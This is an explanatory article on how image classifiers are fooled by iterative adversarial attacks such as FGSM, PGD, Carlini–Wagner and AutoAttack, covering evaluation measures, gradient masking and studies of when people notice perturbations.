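# How Depth and Architecture Affect Image Classifiers' Vulnerability to Iterative Adversarial Attacks

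## Image classifiers, perturbations and the measures of attack success

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "washer" or "sled dog". Nearly all modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which pass the picture through many layers of arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. An adversarial attack adds a small change, called a perturbation, to a picture that the network classifies correctly, in order to make the network report a wrong class. An iterative attack builds the perturbation in many small steps. Some networks withstand larger perturbations than others, and many experiments have tried to determine how much of the difference comes from the number of layers and how much from their design.

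Most of these experiments use one of three labelled image datasets. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and classifiers usually process them at 224×224 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 32×32-pixel colour images in ten classes, and MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

### From pixels to a label

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with a red, green and blue value that is a whole number from 0 to 255. One unit on this scale is a grey level. Many programs divide the values by 255 before passing them to the network, so they range from 0 to 1 and a grey level is 1/255, or about 0.004.

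From these numbers the network computes one raw score per class, the logit. A function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the highest logit, which here is the first.

Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, usually the cross-entropy loss. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives this loss as J(x, y) = −log p(y|x), the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class y of a picture x. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is the true one and 2.41 if the third is. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on unaltered pictures. It does this by computing the gradient of the loss with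 respect to every weight, which is how fast the loss changes as that weight increases.

An attacker holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels instead. Backpropagation computes this gradient too, with the same modest amount of computation. For a 224×224 colour picture, the gradient is a list of 150,528 numbers. The sign of each number shows whether raising or lowering that pixel value would increase the loss, and its magnitude shows how strongly the loss would respond. This holds only for very small changes, because the gradient changes as the picture does.

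### Depth, width and the architecture families

A network's depth is the number of layers it applies one after another, and its width is the number of channels or units in each layer. In a convolutional network, small grids of weights called kernels slide across the image, and each set of kernels produces one channel of output. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to compute a correction to that input.

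An architecture family consists of networks built from the same kind of block at different sizes. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang et al., 2018) briefly describes the main convolutional families. AlexNet (2012) has eight layers, 60 million parameters and kernels as large as 11×11. The VGG networks keep its plain layout but use only 3×3 kernels, and have 16 or 19 layers and about 140 million parameters. Inception networks run kernels of several sizes side by side within a module and stack the outputs. The first version (GoogLeNet) has 22 layers but only 6.7 million parameters.

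ResNets introduced skip connections because gradients tend to vanish on their way back through a very deep plain network, which stalls training. The common versions have 50, 101 and 152 layers. DenseNets go further and connect all the layers within a block to each other. MobileNets, meant for phones, split each convolution into a spatial filter for each channel and a 1×1 step that mixes the channels, which cuts the computation drastically. (The table in Su and colleagues lists 128, 160 and 224 as the MobileNets' layer counts. Those figures are the side lengths of the input pictures in pixels.)

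Two newer families matter for later comparisons. The vision transformer (2020) splits the image into square patches and applies self-attention, which updates each patch's representation using those of all the others. ConvNeXt (2022) is a purely convolutional network that modifies the ResNet layout with larger 7×7 kernels and several design choices from transformers.

Depth is easy to confuse with size. DenseNet-121 is more than seven times as deep as VGG-16 but has about one-seventeenth as many parameters. DenseNet-161 has eight fewer layers than DenseNet-169 but twice the parameters, mostly because its layers are wider. Comparing two off-the-shelf networks therefore almost never isolates the effect of depth.

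### The size of a perturbation

There are two standard measures of a perturbation's size. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attack with a perturbation budget of ε = 8 may change every value in the picture by up to 8 grey levels. The ℓ2 size is the Euclidean distance between the original and perturbed pictures, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

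When all n values in an image change by the same amount c, the ℓ2 size of the change is c√n. A change of 8 grey levels everywhere is 8/255, or about 0.0314, on the 0–1 scale. Its ℓ2 size is about 12.2 for a 224×224×3 ImageNet image, which has 150,528 values, but only about 1.7 for a 32×32×3 CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072. ℓ2 figures from the two datasets are therefore not comparable without correcting for the number of values.

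If spread evenly over an image, the customary ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on ImageNet change each value by 2.3 and 2.0 grey levels, respectively. But the attacker can instead concentrate the change in a few pixels, and a budget of 3.0 is enough to turn three pixels from black to white.

Neither measure closely matches human vision, and a real attacker does not have to stay within a limit on either. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call such limits highly restrictive as a model of real threats. They still defend the limits because they are precise and because a network that fails within them will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

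### Adversarial examples and the fast gradient sign method

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a numerical search could reliably produce slightly altered pictures that a network misclassifies, which they named adversarial examples. Battista Biggio and colleagues published gradient-based attacks on other kinds of classifier in the same year. On ImageNet, some of Szegedy's altered pictures looked identical to the originals. A picture made to fool one network often fooled others with a different architecture or different training data.

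Early explanations of adversarial examples blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued nearly the opposite. A purely linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values. An attacker who raises each value by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative moves the score by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of a weight, because every change pushes the score in the same direction. The perturbation's ℓ∞ size stays at ε however large n is, while its effect grows in proportion to n. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If the weights have similar magnitudes, noise with random signs typically moves the score by about εm√n, so in a 224×224 colour picture the attacker's perturbation is about 388 times as effective.

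A deep network has no single set of weights to align with, so Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient of the loss in its place:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It computes one gradient and takes one step, which changes every pixel value with a non-zero gradient by exactly ε. In their best-known demonstration, a step of a single grey level changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph of a panda. On MNIST they used a much larger ε of 0.25, about 64 grey levels, which leaves the nearly black-and-white digits legible. A classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed images, and a deeper maxout network misclassified 89.4%. The gap is weak evidence about depth because the two models differ in many other ways, but the first classifier's errors show that the weakness is not limited to deep networks.

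Later evidence challenges the linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions within which the output is an exactly linear function of the pixels. If the explanation were right, an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that there is more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. Many small changes can still add up, but this finding undermines the idea that a network is close to linear around each image. It is also a good reason to recompute the gradient during the attack, as iterative attacks do.

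FGSM also made adversarial training practical. This defence trains a network on images that are attacked afresh, against its current weights, as training proceeds. Using FGSM as the attack, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the maxout network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%, though they also made the network larger. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) replaced the single step with an iterative attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), and treated training as a contest between attacker and network. Depth has different effects in ordinarily and adversarially trained networks, so interpreting an experiment's result depends on knowing which kind it used.

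### What the attacker knows and wants

FGSM uses the gradient, which can't be computed without the network's weights. Attacks with full access to the network are called white-box. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and may only be able to submit images and read the network's answers. Such an attacker can try a transfer attack, which makes the perturbation on a network the attacker does have and hopes that it works on the target. White-box tests are stricter, since, as Carlini and colleagues point out, robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box attacker, but not the reverse.

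Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the network predicts the attacker's chosen class t. The targeted attack therefore steps down the gradient of the loss for that class: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, t)). Kurakin and colleagues preferred targeted attacks on ImageNet because many of its 1,000 classes are so similar that an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. Every targeted success on a correctly classified image is also an untargeted success, so a targeted success rate of 60% is stronger evidence of vulnerability than an untargeted rate of 60% at the same ε.

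### Three measures of success

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified pictures that an attack turns into errors, or into the target class if the attack is targeted. Su and colleagues exclude pictures that the network got wrong to begin with, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) likewise divides untargeted successes by the number of correctly classified pictures. Robust accuracy is the share of all test pictures that the network still classifies correctly under attack at a stated ε. For an untargeted attack the two fit together exactly:

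robust accuracy = ordinary accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Minimum distortion is the size of the smallest perturbation that succeeds on a given picture. Researchers report its mean or median across pictures, instead of fixing ε and counting failures. As Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial Frontiers*, robust accuracy at ε is the share of pictures whose minimum distortion exceeds ε, provided that already misclassified pictures are assigned a minimum distortion of zero. Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives a curve that starts at the ordinary accuracy and falls towards zero.

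These measures depend on the strength of the attack. If an attack succeeds at 5 grey levels, the true minimum is at most 5, but it may be smaller. Measured distortions and robust accuracies are therefore upper bounds on the true values, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. The worst case is gradient masking, in which damaging perturbations exist nearby but the gradients do not lead the attack to them.

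Even with perfect attacks, the three measures can rank two networks differently. Suppose network A classifies all ten test pictures correctly, and the minimum distortion is 2 grey levels for five of them and 6 for the other five. Network B classifies only six of the ten correctly, and the minimum distortion is 3 grey levels for two of those and 5 for the other four.

| Measure | Network A | Network B | More robust |
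|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate at ε = 4 | 50% | 33% | B |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 4 | 50% | 40% | A |
| Mean minimum distortion, correctly classified pictures | 4.0 | 4.3 | B |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 2 | 50% | 60% | B |
| Attack success rate at ε = 5 | 50% | 100% | A |

At ε = 4, network B has the lower success rate partly because that rate excludes the four images B misclassified before the attack. Robust accuracy counts those images as errors. Changing ε alone can reverse the networks' ranking on either measure.

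The ranking of real networks by robustness can also change with ε. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared small CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture but different training. At ε = 1, the adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 62%, against 57% for a network trained with a different robust loss. At ε = 4 the figures were 32% and 43%, and at ε = 8 they were 8% and 27%. Of the 22 robustness papers they checked from leading conferences, 12 gave results for only one ε. More recently, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) objects that results are hard to compare because some papers judge attacks by success rate at a fixed budget and others by median perturbation size.

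Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, to rank ten robust ImageNet models at a range of ℓ∞ budgets. Every model's rank changed by at least two places across these budgets. But they found only one pair of models that swapped order above the usual ImageNet budget of 4 grey levels, which suggests that most rank changes happen at smaller perturbations.

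## Pushing Inception v3 towards a chosen class step by step

FGSM computes the gradient once and applies the whole perturbation in one step. Kurakin and colleagues instead took several smaller steps and recomputed the gradient before each one. In 2016 they ran these attacks on a normally trained Inception v3, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

### Two update rules

The basic iterative method, or I-FGSM, is untargeted. It starts from the original picture, x₀ = x, and repeats one update:

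xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ, y)))

Each pixel value moves by the step size α. If the new value is more than ε from the original or outside the range 0 to 255, Clip sets it to the nearest allowed value. With ε = 8, a value that began at 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108, and one that began at 250 can end anywhere from 242 to 255.

The iterative least-likely-class method is targeted. The attacker looks up the class t to which the network gives the lowest probability on the unaltered picture, then keeps t fixed and steps down its loss:

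xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ, t)))

For a picture of a dog, t might be "airplane". This is a hard target, because every other class starts with a higher logit.

Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 grey level. This keeps the pixel values whole numbers, so the attacker can save the result as an ordinary image without rounding. They set the number of steps to min(ε + 4, 1.25ε), a rule of thumb that lets pixel values reach the edge of the allowed range while keeping the computation manageable. It gives 5 steps at ε = 4, 10 at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. At ε = 2 it gives 2.5, so the attack computes only two or three gradients. At ε = 8 the attack has two spare steps, so a value that moves the wrong way once can still end up 8 grey levels from where it began.

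### Closing a gap of 12 logits

The effect of these steps is easiest to follow in the gap between the logits of the true class y and the target class t:

g(x) = z_y(x) − z_t(x)

The network ranks y above t as long as the logit gap g = z_y − z_t is positive. Reducing the target's loss J(x, t) by gradient descent narrows this gap. The gradient of J(x, t) is −∇z_t + Σᵢ pᵢ∇zᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the network assigns to class i. When the network is nearly certain of y, the sum is close to ∇z_y, so the loss gradient is close to ∇z_y − ∇z_t, the gradient of g.

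Suppose, for illustration, that a picture has 150,528 pixel values and that changing one value by 1 grey level changes the gap by 0.00001 logits on average. A signed step moves every value by 1 grey level in the direction that narrows the gap, so it narrows the gap by 150,528 × 0.00001, or about 1.5 logits. At a gap of 12 logits, the network gives the true class about 160,000 times the target's probability. That gap would close in about eight steps, just within a budget of ε = 8.

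A step with random signs is again about 388 times weaker: it moves the gap by only about 0.004 logits, and may widen it. (Inception v3 itself takes 299×299 pictures with 268,203 values. At the same mean gradient, a signed step would close about 2.7 logits.)

The example tracks only two classes. A targeted attack succeeds once t has overtaken all the others, including any that rise along the way.

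### A first-order estimate of minimum distortion

The same reasoning gives a quick estimate of the smallest ε at which t can overtake y. For a small perturbation δ,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x) · δ

If no entry of δ may exceed ε in magnitude, the last term can lower the gap by at most ε‖∇g(x)‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the entries' magnitudes. The perturbation −ε · sign(∇g(x)) lowers it by exactly that much. Setting the new gap to zero gives

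minimum distortion ≈ g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖₁

In the example, this is 12/1.505, or about 8 grey levels. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) derives the general form from Hölder's inequality, with a different norm of the gradient for each way of measuring δ. For an ℓ2 budget, the divisor is the gradient's Euclidean length, as in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018). An untargeted attacker can take the smallest estimate over all the wrong classes.

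For a linear classifier, the estimate is exact except when pixels reach their limits of 0 or 255. Multiplying all the logits by 10 doesn't change the estimate, because the gap and its gradient both grow tenfold. Larger logits alone therefore don't make a deeper network more robust. To be more robust, it needs a larger gap relative to its gradient, or a gradient that changes more as the image changes.

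The linear estimate ignores curvature, the way the gradient changes as the image changes. After the pixels have moved a few grey levels, some entries of the gradient have switched sign, and an attacker who follows the old signs pushes those pixels the wrong way. In a smooth network, the error of the linear estimate grows roughly with the square of the step size. Each of ten steps of size ε/10 has about a hundredth of the error of one step of size ε, so their total error is about a tenth as large. Networks like Inception v3 are piecewise linear, so their gradients change in jumps, but recomputing the gradient at each step corrects for those jumps as well.

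*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) compared first-order estimates of the distance to the decision boundary with the distances found by search. The estimates were generally too small, except for points very close to the boundary. The gradient's direction was not very reliable either. Mądry and colleagues likewise found perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and larger perturbations agreed less with the gradient.

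In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tested one-step and iterative attacks against Inception v3 on 1,000 correctly classified pictures. The one-step attack, even when allowed any ε, reached a randomly chosen target class on 2% of the pictures and the least likely class on none. The iterative attack, with steps of about 1 grey level, reached the random target on 99% and the least likely class on 98%.

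They also found, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, that the target's logit rises almost linearly along the straight line from a picture to its final adversarial version. This fits with the failure of the single step, because an almost straight path to the target class can exist even when the first gradient does not point along it.

### Accuracy of Inception v3 under attack

The companion paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), gives exact figures for an ordinarily trained Inception v3. "Top-5" counts a picture as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-ranked classes.

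| Attack and measure | Unaltered | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class, accuracy | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Iterative least-likely-class, accuracy | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative least-likely-class, top-5 accuracy | 94.1% | 49.3% | 18.8% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| Basic iterative, accuracy | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
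| Basic iterative, top-5 accuracy | 94.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% | 30.2% | 28.8% |

At ε = 2, recomputing the gradient once or twice makes a modest difference. At ε = 16, the one-step attack does slightly worse than at ε = 8, while the iterative attack towards the same class leaves almost no images correctly classified.

The basic method stalls near 26%, although an untargeted attack has the easier goal. It missed perturbations that would have worked. At ε = 16, the least-likely-class attack, with the same step size and number of steps, caused errors on at least a quarter of all the pictures that the basic method left correctly classified.

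One possible reason is a vanishing gradient. For the true class,

∇J(x, y) = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σᵢ≠y pᵢ∇zᵢ

When the network is almost certain, 1 − p_y and all the other probabilities are close to zero, so the gradient is small too. The sign function discards magnitude, so a tiny gradient still works if it is accurate, but the computer may round some of its entries to zero, and those pixels then stop changing. The least-likely-class attack avoids this problem because the gradient of its loss stays large as long as the target's probability is small.

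This explanation is an inference, since Kurakin and colleagues did not report how many gradient entries were zero. At ε = 16, the top-5 figures show that only 2.9% of pictures had their true class in second to fifth place, so the basic attack mostly either pushed the true class out of the top five or left it in first place. This pattern is consistent with the attack never getting started on some pictures. However, Inception v3 is usually trained with label smoothing, which discourages near-certain predictions and should make zero gradients less common.

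Accuracy measures only whether the true class is still ranked first, so a fall in accuracy also does not prove that the pictures reached the target class. A picture of a dog pushed towards "airplane" may end up classified as another breed of dog. When Carlini and Wagner counted only pictures classified as the least likely class, the iterative sign method succeeded on 98% of them, but with no limit on ε and a mean perturbation of about 8 grey levels. So at ε = 2, many of the errors in the table are probably not targeted successes.

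With more steps, even a small budget can be enough. In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye pushed a photograph of a cat towards "guacamole" on Inception v3 with ε = 2, taking 100 steps and using the gradient itself instead of its sign. The probability of "guacamole" was about 1.5% at step 10 (loss 4.19), 56% at step 20 (loss 0.58) and 97% at step 30 (loss 0.03). The rule of Kurakin and colleagues would have stopped the attack after two or three steps, though this example covers only one picture.

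### PGD, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update as the basic iterative method, with a projection that, like Clip, keeps the picture within the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues start it from a random point in that range, and may restart it from many such points and keep the best result. A random start helps when the gradient at the original picture is misleading or zero, and it lets the attacker explore different parts of the range.

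To see how much the starting point matters, Madry et al. ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. For both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks, the runs ended at clearly different perturbations with similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much better maxima. Even if they are right, a high loss is not the same as a wrong label, and later attacks exploited the difference.

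The Carlini–Wagner attack changes the objective. Instead of fixing ε, it searches for a small perturbation that reaches the target, by minimising

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − z_t(x′), 0)

The function f is the amount by which the target's logit falls below the highest other logit. It reaches zero when the two are equal, and after that the attack only shrinks the perturbation. A search over the constant c finds the smallest value for which the attack still succeeds. Because f uses logits, rounding of the probabilities does not affect it. Carlini and Wagner tried seven objectives. The best produced perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst, which was the cross-entropy loss that most earlier attacks had used.

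For ℓ∞ budgets, the attack replaced ‖δ‖ with a penalty on every entry above a threshold and lowered the threshold after each success. On Inception v3 it reached the least likely class for every image, with a mean perturbation of about 2.6 grey levels, compared with about 8 for the iterative sign method, but it took about ten times as long as that method. These figures come from rounded values, but they show how far a measured minimum distortion can exceed the true one.

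AutoAttack removes most of the choices that an attacker can get wrong. Croce and Hein (2020) built it from four attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, and a picture counts as robust only if all four fail. Two of them are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set iterations. It halves the step and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

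One version of Auto-PGD uses cross-entropy. The other uses a targeted form of the difference of logits ratio (DLR), and tries nine target classes. The untargeted form is

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same number, or adding the same number to each, leaves this ratio unchanged.

The third attack, FAB, uses the first-order estimate to search for the smallest distortion. It builds on *DeepFool* (2015), which treats the classifier as linear, steps to the nearest estimated boundary and repeats. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) adds a pull towards the original picture, because DeepFool tends to go further than necessary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and submits up to 5,000 altered pictures to the network.

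Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers that proposed defences. The attack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

### How an attack misses an adversarial example that exists

The simplest cause is that the attack takes too few steps. An attack with N steps of size α can move a pixel value by at most Nα, and even when that is far enough, computing more gradients may lead to a better direction. Mądry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8. Its measured robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps of 2 grey levels, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps of the same size. From a random start, a pixel value may have to move 16 grey levels to cross the whole allowed range, and seven steps cover only 14.

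A step that is too small also wastes the budget. Ten steps of a quarter of a grey level cover 2.5 grey levels, so at ε = 8 a single FGSM step goes more than three times as far. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that, against cybersecurity classifiers that use tabular data rather than images, PGD was weaker than FGSM at a step size of 0.01 and overtook it only at step sizes of 0.05 or more. Steps that are too large keep overshooting the best point.

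In Croce and Hein's tests on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, PGD levelled off at a lower loss than Auto-PGD for every fixed step size they tried, even after 1,000 iterations. The choice of loss mattered more. Across 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the most reliable fixed-step version of PGD and 54.0% under Auto-PGD, both with cross-entropy. Switching Auto-PGD to the DLR loss lowered the figure to 48.5%.

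Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, show that an attack guided by cross-entropy can favor the wrong perturbation even when the gradient is usable. They compared two perturbed versions of one CIFAR-10-style input at ε = 8. In the first, the network gave the true class 30% and its strongest rival 20%, and spread the rest over the other eight classes. In the second, it gave the true class 35% and the rival 57%. The loss depends only on the true class's probability, so it is higher for the first version, even though the network misclassifies only the second. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, Liu and colleagues found that about 1.5% to 3% of images resisted PGD in this way but not another attack.

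Gradient masking is a more serious failure, because extra steps along the same gradients may not help. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe three ways a defence's design can cause it. Some defences include operations with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Others add randomness, so that one gradient poorly represents the average behaviour. Still others pass the picture through a network repeatedly, which makes the computation so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference relied on such effects, and their adapted attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

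The last of these forms matters when comparing networks of different depths. If gradients become less usable as layers are added, an attack may fail more often on the deeper network even though adversarial examples are just as close to the original images.

Large logits can have the same effect without changing the labels. Defensive distillation, a training method that makes logits about 100 times larger, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that the probabilities, and the gradients computed from them, were rounding to zero. Their attack, which used the logits instead, succeeded on every picture. Croce and Hein later attacked a CIFAR-10 defence whose cross-entropy gradient was zero at almost every pixel value. Dividing its logits by a constant, which doesn't change the labels, made PGD effective again.

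### Checks for a failed attack

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails to reach 100% success. Any classifier should fail then, since the attacker can replace the picture altogether.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries within the budget, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
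- A larger ε does not raise the success rate.

The basic iterative attack on Inception v3 nearly meets the last sign, because raising ε from 4 to 16 lowered accuracy only from 28.1% to 25.9%. The targeted attack then exposed the failure.

Passing all five checks does not prove robustness. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the signs might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, they objected that researchers had begun to treat the list as a conclusive test.

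A more direct check is to add steps and restarts until the measured accuracy stops falling, then repeat the attack with a different loss. An attack that sets its step size automatically still needs enough steps. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Auto-PGD was clearly inadequate with 20 or fewer total iterations, and its success rate levelled off only after about 500.

Adding the second loss can also take little computing time. In April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, tested a robust wide ResNet on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, at ε = 8. The network's robust accuracy was 37.4% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy alone and 31.3% under the targeted DLR version. A hybrid that starts with cross-entropy and then switches to the untargeted DLR loss gave 31.4% in about a fifth of the targeted attack's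 time. On a CIFAR-10 network of the same design, cross-entropy alone overstated robust accuracy by only 3 points, so the error from a poor loss can differ between the networks an experiment compares.

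## At what size people notice the perturbation

The few experiments that have tested adversarial perturbations on people suggest that viewers start to notice them somewhere between 4 and 16 grey levels, depending on the picture, the attack and whether viewers can compare the altered picture with the original. Papers on adversarial attacks often call their perturbations imperceptible without testing them on people.

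### Researchers' own estimates

The earliest figures come from Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), who attacked a few hundred ImageNet photographs on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG and examined the results themselves in *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*. Perturbations made from the sign of the gradient became visible at about 15 grey levels. Perturbations made with the numerical search from Szegedy's 2013 work, which concentrates its changes on the object in the picture, became visible only when the largest change reached about 100 grey levels.

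The gap between 15 and 100 arises because the ℓ∞ size measures only the largest change. For both attacks, the average change per pixel value was about 15 grey levels when the perturbation became visible. Luo and colleagues called these values rough and said they depend heavily on the image and the network.

Kurakin and colleagues kept ε to 16 or less in their later experiments because they judged that people would see such changes as slight noise, if at all. At the largest sizes they tried, up to 128, even people could no longer recognise pictures altered by FGSM, whereas the iterative attacks made finer changes that left the content recognisable.

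### With the original alongside

Viewers can spot a perturbation more easily when they see the original next to the altered picture. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (Shah, Jain and colleagues, 2019), 36 people rated 31 such pairs, always with the original on the left. They gave a 1 for no visible difference, a 2 for a visible difference and a 3 for a visible and annoying one. The attacks used the same sign-of-gradient steps as those on classifiers, but targeted networks that locate body joints.

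Shah and colleagues fitted a normal curve to the ratings and used it to estimate how often people noticed a difference. Their estimates are too low at small ε. At ε = 4, they estimated a 17% chance of noticing, but the mean rating was 1.44. If only 17% of the ratings had been 2 or 3, the mean could not have exceeded 1.35. Their percentages match the area under the curve above 2, which leaves out many of the people who answered exactly 2.

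| ε | Mean rating | Published chance of noticing | Lowest share that fits the mean | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 1% | 7% | 13% |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1% | 8% | 14% |
| 4 | 1.44 | 17% | 22% | 39% |
| 8 | 1.96 | 48% | 48% | 66% |
| 16 | 2.54 | 78% | 77% | 88% |
| 32 | 2.86 | 98% | 93% | 97% |

The lowest share comes from assuming that everyone who noticed a difference rated it 3. The estimated share also uses the spread of the fitted curve to work out the mix of 2s and 3s, assuming the curve describes individual ratings. Doubling ε from 1 to 2 hardly changed the mean rating, so most of the differences people reported at those sizes were probably false alarms. Shah and colleagues do not report showing people pairs of identical pictures, which would have measured false alarms directly.

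In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) showed 26 people pairs of face photographs side by side and asked which one was perturbed. People could answer the first, the second, or that both were the same. Each person judged 30 pairs at each perturbation size ε, for a total of 780 answers per size. They picked the perturbed photograph 35% of the time at ε = 4, 60.8% at ε = 8 and 88.3% at ε = 16.

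Xu and colleagues concluded that people could not see the changes at ε = 4 because only 35% of answers were correct, close to the 33% expected from random guessing among three options. But every pair contained an altered picture, so someone who saw no difference and answered "the same" would always be wrong. If people who saw nothing guessed at random, only about 3% of the answers at ε = 4 reflect real detection. If they answered "the same", all 35% do. Under the same two assumptions, real detection ranges from 41% to 61% at ε = 8 and from 82% to 88% at ε = 16.

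Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, did include identical pairs. They showed 35 people 80 ImageNet photographs, each paired once with itself and once with each of two altered versions. The 240 pairs appeared in random order for 5 seconds each, and people answered "Identical" or "Different". People almost always recognised the identical pairs.

One of the altered versions came from a targeted form of the basic iterative method. People called these pairs identical significantly less than half the time, so they usually saw the difference. With no tight limit on ε, the attack kept changing the picture by about 1 grey level per step until Inception v3 was 99% confident in the wrong class. The experiment therefore shows that people often notice high-confidence attacks, but it does not show the size at which a perturbation becomes noticeable.

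### With no original to compare

Outside an experiment, viewers seldom have the original image to compare. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people online to judge bird photographs one at a time. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions, unaltered and at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8. People missed almost all of the smallest changes, but detected most of the altered pictures at ε = 4 and more than 80% at ε = 8.

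Four in five of these pictures were altered, so someone who answered "perturbed" every time would detect all the altered ones. The low detection rate at ε = 1 shows that people did not do this, and it suggests that they seldom flagged unaltered pictures either. They did have some help, because before the test they saw examples of unaltered pictures alongside pictures at ε = 8 and ε = 1. Each photograph also appeared five times, so they could compare the versions from memory.

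Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found much lower detection rates. Ten groups of people looked at 50 pictures, half of them perturbed, and labelled each as perturbed or clean without seeing the originals.

| ε | Altered pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged | All answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 60% |
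| 16 | 42% | 2% | 70% |

Guessing would give 50% correct answers, so people detected some of the changes even at ε = 8. They still missed more than half of the altered pictures at ε = 16, whereas Redgrave and Czajka's participants found more than 80% at ε = 8.

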